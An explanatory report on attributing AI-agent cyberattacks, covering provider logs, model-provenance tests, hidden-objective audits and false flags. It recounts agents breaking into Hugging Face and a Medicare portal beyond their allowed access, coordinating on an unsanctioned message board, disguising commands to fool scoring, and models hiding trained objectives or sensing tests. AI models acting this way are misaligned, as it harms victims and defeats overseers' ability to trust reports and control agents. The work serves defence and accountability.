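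Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It bases this on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but it does not explain the calculation. In one of its examples, people worked for 2 to 10 minutes and Claude for 1 to 4 hours. In another, people worked for 5 to 20 minutes and Claude for 2 to 6 hours. If the shortest human times go with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, people supplied only about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20% for human effort must therefore measure something else, perhaps the importance of the decisions.

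Because Claude sometimes claimed access it did not have, Anthropic would have needed evidence from the targets to confirm the break-ins.

The link to China is harder to assess. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Anthropic had high confidence that the group was state-sponsored. In its report, however, Anthropic does not say whether it based this judgment on payments, network addresses, language, working hours or information from a government. The choice of targets fits espionage, and Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams, but a contractor or a criminal group selling access might do the same.

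Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file hashes, which other organizations can look for in their own logs. When Mandiant attributed attacks to Unit 61398 in 2013, it published more than 3,000 indicators. According to its report, Anthropic notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organizations. That would help those organizations, but it does not let outsiders check the attribution.

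Publishing indicators might have been less useful than usual in this case because the group relied mainly on public hacking tools, whose file hashes would also turn up in legitimate testers' work. Server addresses and a general description of the evidence for the Chinese connection would have been more useful. The naming of groups has continued, and an index entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 labels in the same style. A label helps the provider keep track of a group, but other investigators cannot connect it to their own cases unless they know what the group's activity looks like.

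### The Hugging Face attack: two halves of the evidence

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, because the agents came from its own test of how well its models could hack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) shows how much a capable victim can learn about an attack without outside help. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack from many short-lived computing environments, apparently using a harness based on one for security research. It did not know which model the system used or whether a provider hosted that model.

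Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later added the company to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models for security work.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two investigations came together:

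- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its own data.
- On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked it to agents taking a hacking test, but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and contacted the company again.
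- Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It had also found the same storage account, and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, in its own evidence.

Each match would have been weaker evidence alone. The agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The server name might have meant that OpenAI was another victim whose computers the attacker had passed through. But the credentials and server name, together with the shared storage account and OpenAI's records of its agents' actions, made any other explanation unlikely. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the attackers.

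OpenAI had logs of its agents' activity throughout, but nobody connected them with the attack until a week after it ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. Earlier, on 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious network scanning to the same hacking test and decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal server, and two days later they resumed the tests. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

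Investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning to find out how many had taken part in the attack and what they were trying to do. OpenAI let two people from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

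METR's account of the motive also differs from OpenAI's initial one, which was that the models attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions from its database. METR found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as a correct answer. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained the text. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never added such a check.

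The victim could see which files the agents took, but not the mistaken belief that led to the theft. Someone with only that evidence would probably have concluded that the agents were stealing answers.

The agents also developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scoring system, but the same trick could mislead an investigator. Developers should therefore compare transcripts with network records that the agents cannot change, as investigators do with files from an attacker's server.

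### The Medicare portal: a victim who had to wait

Hugging Face had its own evidence to compare with OpenAI's, but the Australian government apparently noticed nothing when an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents presented to parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company sent an email on 10 September.

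| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim found signs of an attack | By 16 July | Apparently not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connected its agents with the incident | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from the start of the break-in | 9 days | 83 days |

OpenAI took up to 54 of those 83 days to find the incident, then waited at least 29 more days before telling the victim. Having to search billions of runs may explain much of the time it took to find the incident, but not the wait to tell the victim.

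The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's staff then spent several days confirming the weakness in the portal. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, reports the government's anger at OpenAI, but the government caused part of the delay.

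OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records or personal information. It offered to supply evidence, which the government would need because its own logs from June might be incomplete. An organization that learns of an intrusion three months late may have already deleted the logs it would need to check the developer's account.

A canary would not have helped here, because nobody knew there was an agent to trace. An agent identifier might have helped if OpenAI had attached one to the agent's traffic and Services Australia had recorded it, but somebody would still have had to notice that the visit was unusual.

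### Stolen accounts, resellers and divided attacks

A correct match can lead to the wrong person if the attacker used a stolen key, because the provider's account and payment records identify the customer it was stolen from. The logs are still useful because they contain the attacker's prompts and the network address from which the key was used. The provider can compare these with the customer's normal activity, which might show when the key was stolen.

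When a system uses a model through a reseller such as OpenRouter, the model's developer may see only the reseller's account. Investigators then have to ask the reseller which customer sent a particular request. Chocron and colleagues include resellers in their protocol because these companies can search their own logs. Tracing fails if the reseller keeps no logs, ignores the investigators, or knows its customers only by a username and a cryptocurrency payment. An operator can choose a reseller for those reasons.

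Splitting an attack among providers creates a different problem. Chocron and colleagues mention one operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. If one model reads the victim's files and another only plans the next step from a short summary, a canary may identify only the account using the first model.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for warnings and an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which model providers and cloud companies would pool their evidence of attacks by agents. Providers could then notice that two accounts at different companies were working on the same target. They would have to agree on how much customer data to share, and the exchange would lack evidence from any provider that did not join.

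### When the provider investigates itself

Tracing depends on the provider's honesty. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider searches faithfully and preserves its records, and their protocol does not address dishonest providers. That assumption is weakest when the provider's own agent caused the harm, because a full answer could expose the company to lawsuits and embarrassment.

Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity for weeks.

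Outside investigators can help, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says these removals did not affect its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. It also says OpenAI was forthcoming with data and invited the team back twice. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that in some editorial decisions it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

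The team also had only six days on site to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR did not check OpenAI's technical report, which was outside its remit. The findings about numbers and motive therefore have some independent support, while the account of when OpenAI's staff noticed each warning comes mainly from OpenAI.

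A victim can reduce this dependence by keeping its own evidence. Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account against its own list of stolen credentials and more than 17,000 recorded actions. Services Australia had much less evidence to compare. A regulator with the power to demand logs would be another check, but it would need to know about the incident first.

### Operators who run their own models

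If the operator runs an open-weight model privately, these methods have no model provider account to find, but other records may exist. If the operator rents the computers, the cloud company has an account, a payment record and a history of which machines were running. It does not normally keep the prompts, but it can tell investigators who rented a server that contacted the victim. A site that hosts open-weight models may have a record of who downloaded one, but thousands of other people will have downloaded the same file.

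A victim may not know whether there is a provider to ask. Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one, and the model turned out to be hosted by the company that built it. Identifying a model from its behaviour can narrow the list of possible providers, but many companies host the same open-weight models, and an operator can run one privately. In that case, investigators would have to find the computer that runs the model, which may still contain the operator's prompts and the weights.

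## Finding a captured model's origin and purpose in its weights

Defenders capture a model's weights less often than anything else, and no public report describes investigators identifying an attacker by examining them. The BOSSAI case came close, since the operator ran altered models locally and Acronis could examine the whole environment, but the published conclusions came from the agents' files. The evidence for what weights can reveal comes from research on public models and on models that researchers trained to hide something.

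### What the accompanying files show

Investigators should first compare the hash of the weights file with the hashes of public models. If one matches, the operator did not change the weights, so everything outsiders have learned about the public model applies to the captured one. A mismatch means little, because even compressing a model to save memory changes the hash.

Two small files that usually accompany the weights can help narrow down the model's origin. The configuration file describes the architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. The tokenizer file lists and numbers the pieces of text that the model reads and writes, often more than 100,000. Model families use different lists, and a developer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further) usually keeps the original list because the weights depend on its numbering. Extra entries may show what somebody added, such as special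 markers for calling tools.

Neither file proves that one model descends from another, because developers borrow each other's designs. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) examined seven public models, including some from the Amber, Baichuan and Yi families, that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 but began from their own random weights.

### Testing weights for a common ancestor

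Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the result keeps traces of the random weights the original model started from. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models were trained from separate random starts.

Each layer of a model has thousands of hidden units, which compute intermediate values. Their order is arbitrary, because rearranging the units along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, whereas models from separate starts have unrelated orders. The simplest version of the test has four steps:

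1. Measure how similar the captured model's weights are to those of a known model.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat this T times, and count the number of shuffled copies, k, that are at least as similar as the original.
4. Calculate p = (1 + k) ÷ (T + 1).

If the two models are unrelated, the original order is like any random shuffle, so p is equally likely to take any of its possible values. If an investigator makes 99 shuffled copies and 30 of them are at least as similar to the other model as the original is, p is 0.31, which is no evidence of a relationship. If none of them are, p is 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 shuffles.

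A value of 0.01 may not be small enough, because an investigator who compared a captured model with 300 unrelated public models would get about three values that low by chance. More shuffles would help but take more computing, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version of the test. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the units pair up in the same order. It uses a formula to calculate the probability of that happening by chance in each layer, then combines the results.

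These tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the same architecture. For the faster version, the p-values were too small for the computer's number format to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. A simple comparison of the models' outputs was much less reliable. By that measure, a model descended from Llama 2 looked less like it than two unrelated models did.

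An attacker can defeat the basic tests by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which does not affect how well the model works. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test using two sets of connections that an attacker apparently has to shuffle in the same way. It matches the units once with each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. The test still detected the relationship after they retrained any one of a model's 32 main blocks of hidden units from scratch. It can also compare models with different architectures and show which layers one took from the other. However, its p-values are only approximate, and nobody can list every way an attacker might disguise a model.

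Thakur and Khoury use a different calculation that shuffling does not change. It separated related from unrelated models perfectly in their tests, but most of those models were tiny, with about 30 million parameters or fewer. In a small check on full-sized public models, it correctly identified three as descendants of Llama 2 and seven as unrelated, though they shared its architecture.

### Testing answers instead of weights

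Sometimes investigators can query a model but cannot read its weights, for example because it runs on a server they have located but not seized. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The test gives the suspect model and a possible parent the same random text fragments and counts how often both predict the same next token. It then repeats the comparison between the suspect and control models that are not the suspect's parents.

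Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. That gap is far too large to be chance, so it counts as a match. But similar training data can also produce agreement, so the controls should include models built for the same kind of work. If all the controls are general models, the test might wrongly match two unrelated hacking models.

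In two collections totaling more than 600 models, Nikolić and colleagues found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches they reported were correct. The largest model had four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A newer method tests whether two models make the same mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, choose 40 multiple-choice questions that the known model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models seldom do. They then check whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. On 770 pairs of models, the method reached an AUC of 0.967 and identified 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated ones.

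On the same pairs, the older method, by Nikolić and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.556, hardly better than guessing. This was largely because some models received the prompts as plain text and others received them in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the older method reached 0.988 and *Stemma* 0.965, though *Stemma* still found more related pairs at the 1% error rate. An investigator who has captured the weights can choose the format, so the older method may work better in that case than the first result suggests.

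Zhang and colleagues say their scores should not be the sole basis for attribution. Neither method has been tested against an attacker who changes a model's answers to avoid a match.

A model's weights and answers can suggest different origins if it learned by imitating another model, a process called distillation. The imitator may repeat the original's mistakes, but if its training started from random weights, the weight tests will correctly find no common ancestor. So if two models' answers match but their weights don't, the builder could have trained one on the other's output.

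### Why a match does not identify the person who adapted the model

A match between two models' weights shows that they have a common ancestor, but not which came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues try to recover the order in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and later descendants inherit some of that increase. When the researchers had the training examples, their method identified the correct parent 74% of the time, against about 17% for a random guess among six candidates. But the method requires a list of all the training tasks and a copy of every model in the family tree, which investigators of an attack are unlikely to have.

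For most captured models, who did the last round of training will matter more than which of two related models was derived from the other. A public base model usually has a known release date, so the order is easy to establish. Showing that an attacker's model descends from Llama 2 would no more implicate Meta than finding Windows on an attacker's laptop would implicate Microsoft.

Identifying the base model that a captured model was built from does not necessarily reveal who trained it further. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked online in January 2024, descends from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their result did not point to Mistral, the French company that had done the further training. The public knew of Mistral's role because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had acknowledged it.

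Comparing a captured model with a second captured model could be more useful than comparing it with a public one. If two models from separate attacks share changes that are absent from their public base, the attackers may have the same supplier, as with rare private copies of ARTEX. Such changes may be detectable. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that the geometry of the weights reflects differences in the amount of data and the method used for later training, even among models with the same base. But unrelated developers who follow the same public training recipe might produce similar changes, so investigators would also need to know how common the recipe is.

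### From fine-tuning to purpose

A captured model's purpose is easiest to read from instructions in a prompt or memory file. If the model came without instructions, investigators can look at how someone changed it, but they need to know which base model it started from.

Some changes to a model leave a recognizable pattern in its weights. A common way to "abliterate" a model, as in the BOSSAI case, is to remove a single direction in its internal calculations that is associated with refusing requests. Subtracting the base model's weights from the altered model's then leaves a very simple mathematical pattern. This pattern would show that somebody wanted a model that refuses less, but many people download such models for reasons other than attacks.

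To find out what a model studied, investigators could adapt the measure that Ogawa and colleagues use for ancestry:

d = average log-probability per token in the captured model − the same average in the base model

Suppose investigators suspect that a model was built to attack a water company, so they give the captured model and its base the manual for the company's control system. If the captured model typically assigns each token twice the probability that the base does, d is ln 2, or about 0.69. If d is close to zero for manuals from other industries, the builder probably trained the captured model on this manual or something very similar. Investigators must already suspect the water company to run this test, just as analysts had to know about Natanz to make much sense of Stuxnet's numbers.

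### Searching for a hidden objective

A builder can also train a model to pursue an objective and deny having it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic did this to a version of Claude and asked four teams to find the objective. The model sought high scores from reward models, AI systems that grade answers during training. It had learned 52 invented biases of these graders, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes.

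Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only question the model through an API and failed to find it. One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message. Anthropic had trained the model to conceal the objective when speaking as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user. Investigators who hold the weights can use this technique freely, whereas many APIs allow only ordinary chat.

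Investigators who capture a model will rarely get its training data too, so they would have more access than the team that failed but less than the teams that succeeded. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a situation closer to theirs. According to the paper, earlier tools had helped auditors mainly by leading them to the revealing training data. The new tool instead works on activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. One copy of the model turns the activations into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that explanation. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

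An AI auditor using this tool, but without access to training data, found the motive behind a similar model's odd behaviour 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other ways of examining activations. The tool's explanations can also be wrong, and sometimes mention phrases that never appeared in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

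These experiments involved a single planted objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess and had an AI agent investigate each one. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used the same models to test a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They trained it on many versions of one base model, each with known planted behaviours, then attached it to a version not used in the training.

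| Test | What the auditors had | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | Weights and sample training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| 2025 auditing game | API access only | 0 of 1 team |
| Similar model, 2026 | Explanations of activations, no training data | 12–15% |
| Similar model, 2026 | Other tools, no training data | Under 3% |
| *AuditBench* | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| *AuditBench* | Best tool in the original study | 58.0% |
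| *AuditBench* | Self-description add-on | 59% |

The add-on's lead is probably small. Shenoy and colleagues report a score of 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of raw text. The November 2026 paper *WaXup* reports further improving models' descriptions of themselves by also training the add-on on blends of several models.

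The *AuditBench* percentages also make the task look easier than a real investigation. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as a success. An investigator with ten theories about a captured model would not know which was correct. For the models hardest to audit, average success was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

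When the investigating agent could adjust a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

An investigation can also uncover some of a model's behaviours without revealing their purpose. Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on a model with the same kind of hidden objective as in the 2025 game. The add-on revealed 16 of 52 related behaviours but never the goal that connected them. With an attacker's model, investigators might similarly learn that it tends to select certain file types and avoid certain countries, but not what it was collecting or for whom.

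A model's internal representations can sometimes show an objective clearly. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's activations with patterns common to a set of reference models and studies what remains. For three planted objectives, including promoting an invented dessert, the leftover patterns were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on relevant prompts as on ordinary ones. Suppressing these patterns stopped the behaviour. But the researchers already knew which prompts would bring out each objective, and an investigator would first have to find them.

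Researchers planted all these objectives, usually through a short period of narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and that success may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. An attacker's deliberate fine-tuning may resemble the planted cases more closely than an accidental fault would, though an attacker can also work harder to conceal it.

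### Why a model may behave differently in the laboratory

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger, which might be a phrase, a date or the name of a network. Testers cannot try every possibility. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and checking a million a second would take about three million years. Investigators can make the best guesses from other evidence in the case. If stolen files or target lists mention a power company, they can build a copy of its network and see what the model does there.

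Knowing the base model may help here too. Ogawa and colleagues cite one recent backdoor detector that works less well without the base model's weights.

Even if investigators obtain the training data, examining it may not settle the question either. Examples that have little effect on their own might create a backdoor when a builder combines them with other data. An investigator who tested only the suspicious examples might therefore wrongly conclude they were harmless.

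A builder might include a backdoor as a self-destruct trigger, so a backdoor is not always evidence of a plan to harm the target. Investigators should test what the trigger does in isolation before drawing conclusions.

A model may also suspect a test without any planted trigger. Anthropic reports that recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a scenario is a safety test. Such a suspicion makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

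A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In one coding test with opportunities for destructive actions, Anthropic's explanations of the model's activations showed signs of test awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, such signs appeared in less than 1% of cases. Investigators could make a test more convincing by restoring the agent's own memory files and replaying the context it had during the attack, with simulated servers in place of the real ones.

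Running a model does not normally change its weights, but during months of operation an agent may rewrite its notes, summarize old instructions badly or adopt an intermediate goal as its main one. Investigators who start the captured model with an empty memory will not see these changes. If the agent also retrains itself, its weights will change too, and two copies from the same operation may have different aims. Investigators would then need dated copies to distinguish what the builder put in from what developed later.

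### The builder's purpose and the agent's aim

A model's weights may contain no trace of the reason for an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their motive came from the circumstances of the test they were taking, which nobody could have recovered from the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Investigators with only those weights might have found a willingness to break rules to succeed, but no plan to attack Hugging Face.

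Evidence about the builder's purpose comes mainly from deliberate changes to the model, and it may not match what the prompts and session logs reveal about the operator and the agent. Suppose a captured model was fine-tuned on one power company's manuals, its prompt tells it to steal customer records, and its logs show it disabling a hospital's backups to avoid detection. The fine-tuning suggests that someone prepared the model to attack the power company, but it does not show that the operator knew this or wanted to harm the hospital.

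A hidden loyalty is also weak evidence of a sponsor. *AuditBench* gave models a preference for Russian interests without Russia's involvement, and an attacker could do the same to mislead whoever captures the system.

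## How certain an attribution can be, and who is responsible

A hidden preference in a model, a comment in Russian and a familiar server address can each be explained in several ways. Investigators therefore have to combine clues to estimate how probable an attribution is. Governments and courts must then decide whether that probability is high enough to act on, and who is legally responsible for what the agent did.

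### Combining clues

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 × …

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the clue if the suspect carried out the attack, divided by the chance of seeing it if someone else did. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability that the suspect did it unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

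Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% probability) that a certain group attacked a hospital. They then find a server address linked to the group (likelihood ratio 5), a password the group has used before (4) and activity during the group's usual working hours (3). The odds become 1/9 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60/9, or about 6.7 to 1, a probability of 87%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that for any given culprit, finding one clue does not make the others more likely. Suppose a security company had published all three details in one report. An imitator could then copy all three as easily as one, so together they count only as a single clue with a ratio of 5. The odds are then 5 to 9, a probability of 36%.

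When an attacker uses an agent, the pieces of evidence can be less independent than they look. The harness, the software that runs the agent, may determine the attacker's pace, file names and choice of tools, so three apparent matches with a known group could all result from one decision to download the same harness.

The conclusion depends as much on the starting odds as on the clues. If investigators had started with odds of 1 to 99, the three independent clues would have raised the probability to only 38%. Investigators also have to include accidents and previously unseen groups among the possible explanations. Those who compared only known hacking groups after the Hugging Face attack would have left out the right answer.

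An attribution that also names a sponsor is less certain, because both claims must be true. If there is an 87% chance that the group attacked the hospital, and a 70% chance that it was working for a government if it did, the chance of both is 0.87 × 0.70, or about 61%.

An attacker may also have planted a clue. Let a be the chance that the clue appears if the group is responsible, b the chance that it appears by coincidence if someone else is, and f the chance that someone else would plant it. Then

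likelihood ratio = a ÷ [f + (1 − f) × b]

If a is 50%, b is 1% and nobody would plant the clue, the ratio is 50. It falls to 4.6 if one in ten other attackers would plant the clue, and to 1.6 if three in ten would. The ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ f, so even a perfect match is weak evidence if many attackers would fake it.

### Olympic Destroyer, a false flag that failed

On 9 February 2018, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, attackers released malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer. It took the Games' website offline, stopped some people from printing tickets and knocked out reporters' Wi-Fi, according to SBS's *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* also lists two resort hotels, a supplier of software for ski resorts and the IT company Atos in France as victims.

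Within days of the Olympic Destroyer attack, research teams had found features in the malware that they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, as NATO CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* recounts. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* concluded that the similarities offered many leads but did not establish who was responsible. It also suggested that the mixture of features might be a deliberate attempt to confuse researchers.

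The strongest clue pointed to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains that Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component overwrote files with zeroes in much the same way as an older Lazarus program. That alone was weak evidence, but the two programs also had identical Rich headers. A Rich header is an undocumented record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in most Windows programs, listing the tools that built the program and how many parts each one produced. The match suggested that the same people had built both programs on the same system.

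Kaspersky found the match on 13 February but did not announce a link, because the match "seemed too good to be true". According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the motive and some of the methods its staff saw at a victim's site in South Korea also did not fit Lazarus, so they checked whether the header matched the rest of the program.

Someone had copied the Lazarus header into the wiper. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft tool from 1998, but the wiper contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The wiper also referred to a Windows file that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. When the analysts reconstructed the program and built it with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header.

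The attackers also made a mistake. On the day of the attack, somebody in France uploaded another copy of the wiper, with a header that appeared genuine, to a malware-scanning site. If the copy's timestamp is accurate, the attackers built it less than two hours after they hit the hotels. They had also removed a 60-minute delay before shutdown. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to add the forged header.

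The forgery misled investigators for a few weeks at most. Exposing it turned the best evidence against Lazarus into evidence slightly in its favour, since a group has little reason to forge its own signature. The case was therefore more encouraging than the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk suggested when he told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" (The Japan Times, *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat*, 2018).

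However, exposing the forgery did not reveal who made it. Unnamed US officials blamed Russia in The Washington Post that month, but the United States did not charge anyone until October 2020, when it accused six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. None of them has stood trial.

### What agents make cheaper to fake

An agent could have avoided both errors that exposed Olympic Destroyer by comparing the forged header with the program's contents before release and applying the same disguise to every copy, even in a rushed operation. Conscia uses the term "attribution poisoning" for a broader kind of disguise, in which an operator tells an agent to adopt another group's techniques, naming habits and timing.

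False clues can also appear without any plan to deceive. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper on European policy, warns that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals and hallucinations. For example, many of the agents that gave honeypots the names of discontinued models had no instructions to lie.

Not every clue has become cheap to fake:

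| Clue | Cost of faking it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language, comments and file names | Almost nothing | A model can write them in any style |
| Another group's commands and working hours | Low, once someone has published them | An agent can follow a written description |
| Unpublished code or a private signing key | High | The attacker has to steal or buy it |
| Accounts and servers with a long history | High | The attacker has to wait years or take over someone else's |
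| Records at a provider, bank or telephone company | High | The attacker has to alter systems that belong to others |
| A consistent choice of victims | High | The attacker has to spend effort on targets it does not want |

Even evidence that is hard to forge may be forged, particularly by a government. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and used them for its own attacks. An investigator who traced those servers correctly could still have accused the wrong country. Capable agents may also make such takeovers easier, because they are good at breaking into servers.

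Conscia also counts an attacker's tolerance for risk among the clues that may remain useful. Skill has become a less reliable clue. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious use and concluded that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones no longer work as well.

### Confidence and proof

Intelligence agencies express certainty in two ways, and readers often confuse them. Words such as "likely" describe how probable a conclusion is. Under US intelligence rules, "likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95% and "almost certainly" 95% to 99%. "High", "moderate" and "low" confidence describe the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the estimate.

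In the hospital example, the 87% result would count as "very likely". But suppose investigators had guessed the three ratios, and the true value of each could be as low as half or as high as twice the guess. The true probability could be anywhere from 45% to 98%, so they should report low confidence. If large collections of past attacks supported the ratios, investigators could report the same 87% with high confidence.

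Courts use a different set of standards. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, describe four, from lowest to highest:

- *Prima facie* evidence is enough to support a claim unless the other side rebuts it.
- A preponderance of evidence means that the evidence for a claim outweighs the evidence against it.
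- Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no room for rational doubt, and criminal courts require it.

Legal standards of proof have no official percentages, but an 87% probability would meet a preponderance test and should not be enough for a criminal conviction. If courts convicted 100 defendants on evidence of that strength, about 13 would be innocent. Criminal prosecutors also have to prove what a particular person did and intended, so evidence strong enough to accuse a government may not be enough to convict anyone.

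No international rule fixes how sure a government must be before it responds to a cyberattack. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that more severe responses should require stronger evidence. A government might expel diplomats on evidence that would not justify disabling another country's servers. The Chinese authors argue that governments acting alone must still meet some minimum standard. The European authors find no specific standard outside the courts, but point out that a government may itself break international law if it responds against the wrong state.

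Governments do not have to publish their evidence either. No country that has set out its views on cyber operations accepts a legal duty to do so, although Russia has said that states should not make public accusations without technical evidence. The Chinese authors warn that secrecy raises the risk of false accusations. But publishing the evidence can help future forgers, as the hospital example shows.

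Investigators may have broken the law to get evidence from a captured system, for instance by entering a command server in another country without permission. The International Court of Justice faced a similar issue in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, after the British navy swept for mines in Albanian waters without Albania's consent. The court condemned the operation but still relied on the evidence it produced. The Chinese authors think governments should not base public accusations on evidence they obtained unlawfully. The European authors think a government can rely on such evidence, as long as the attribution is correct and the government answers separately for how it got the evidence.

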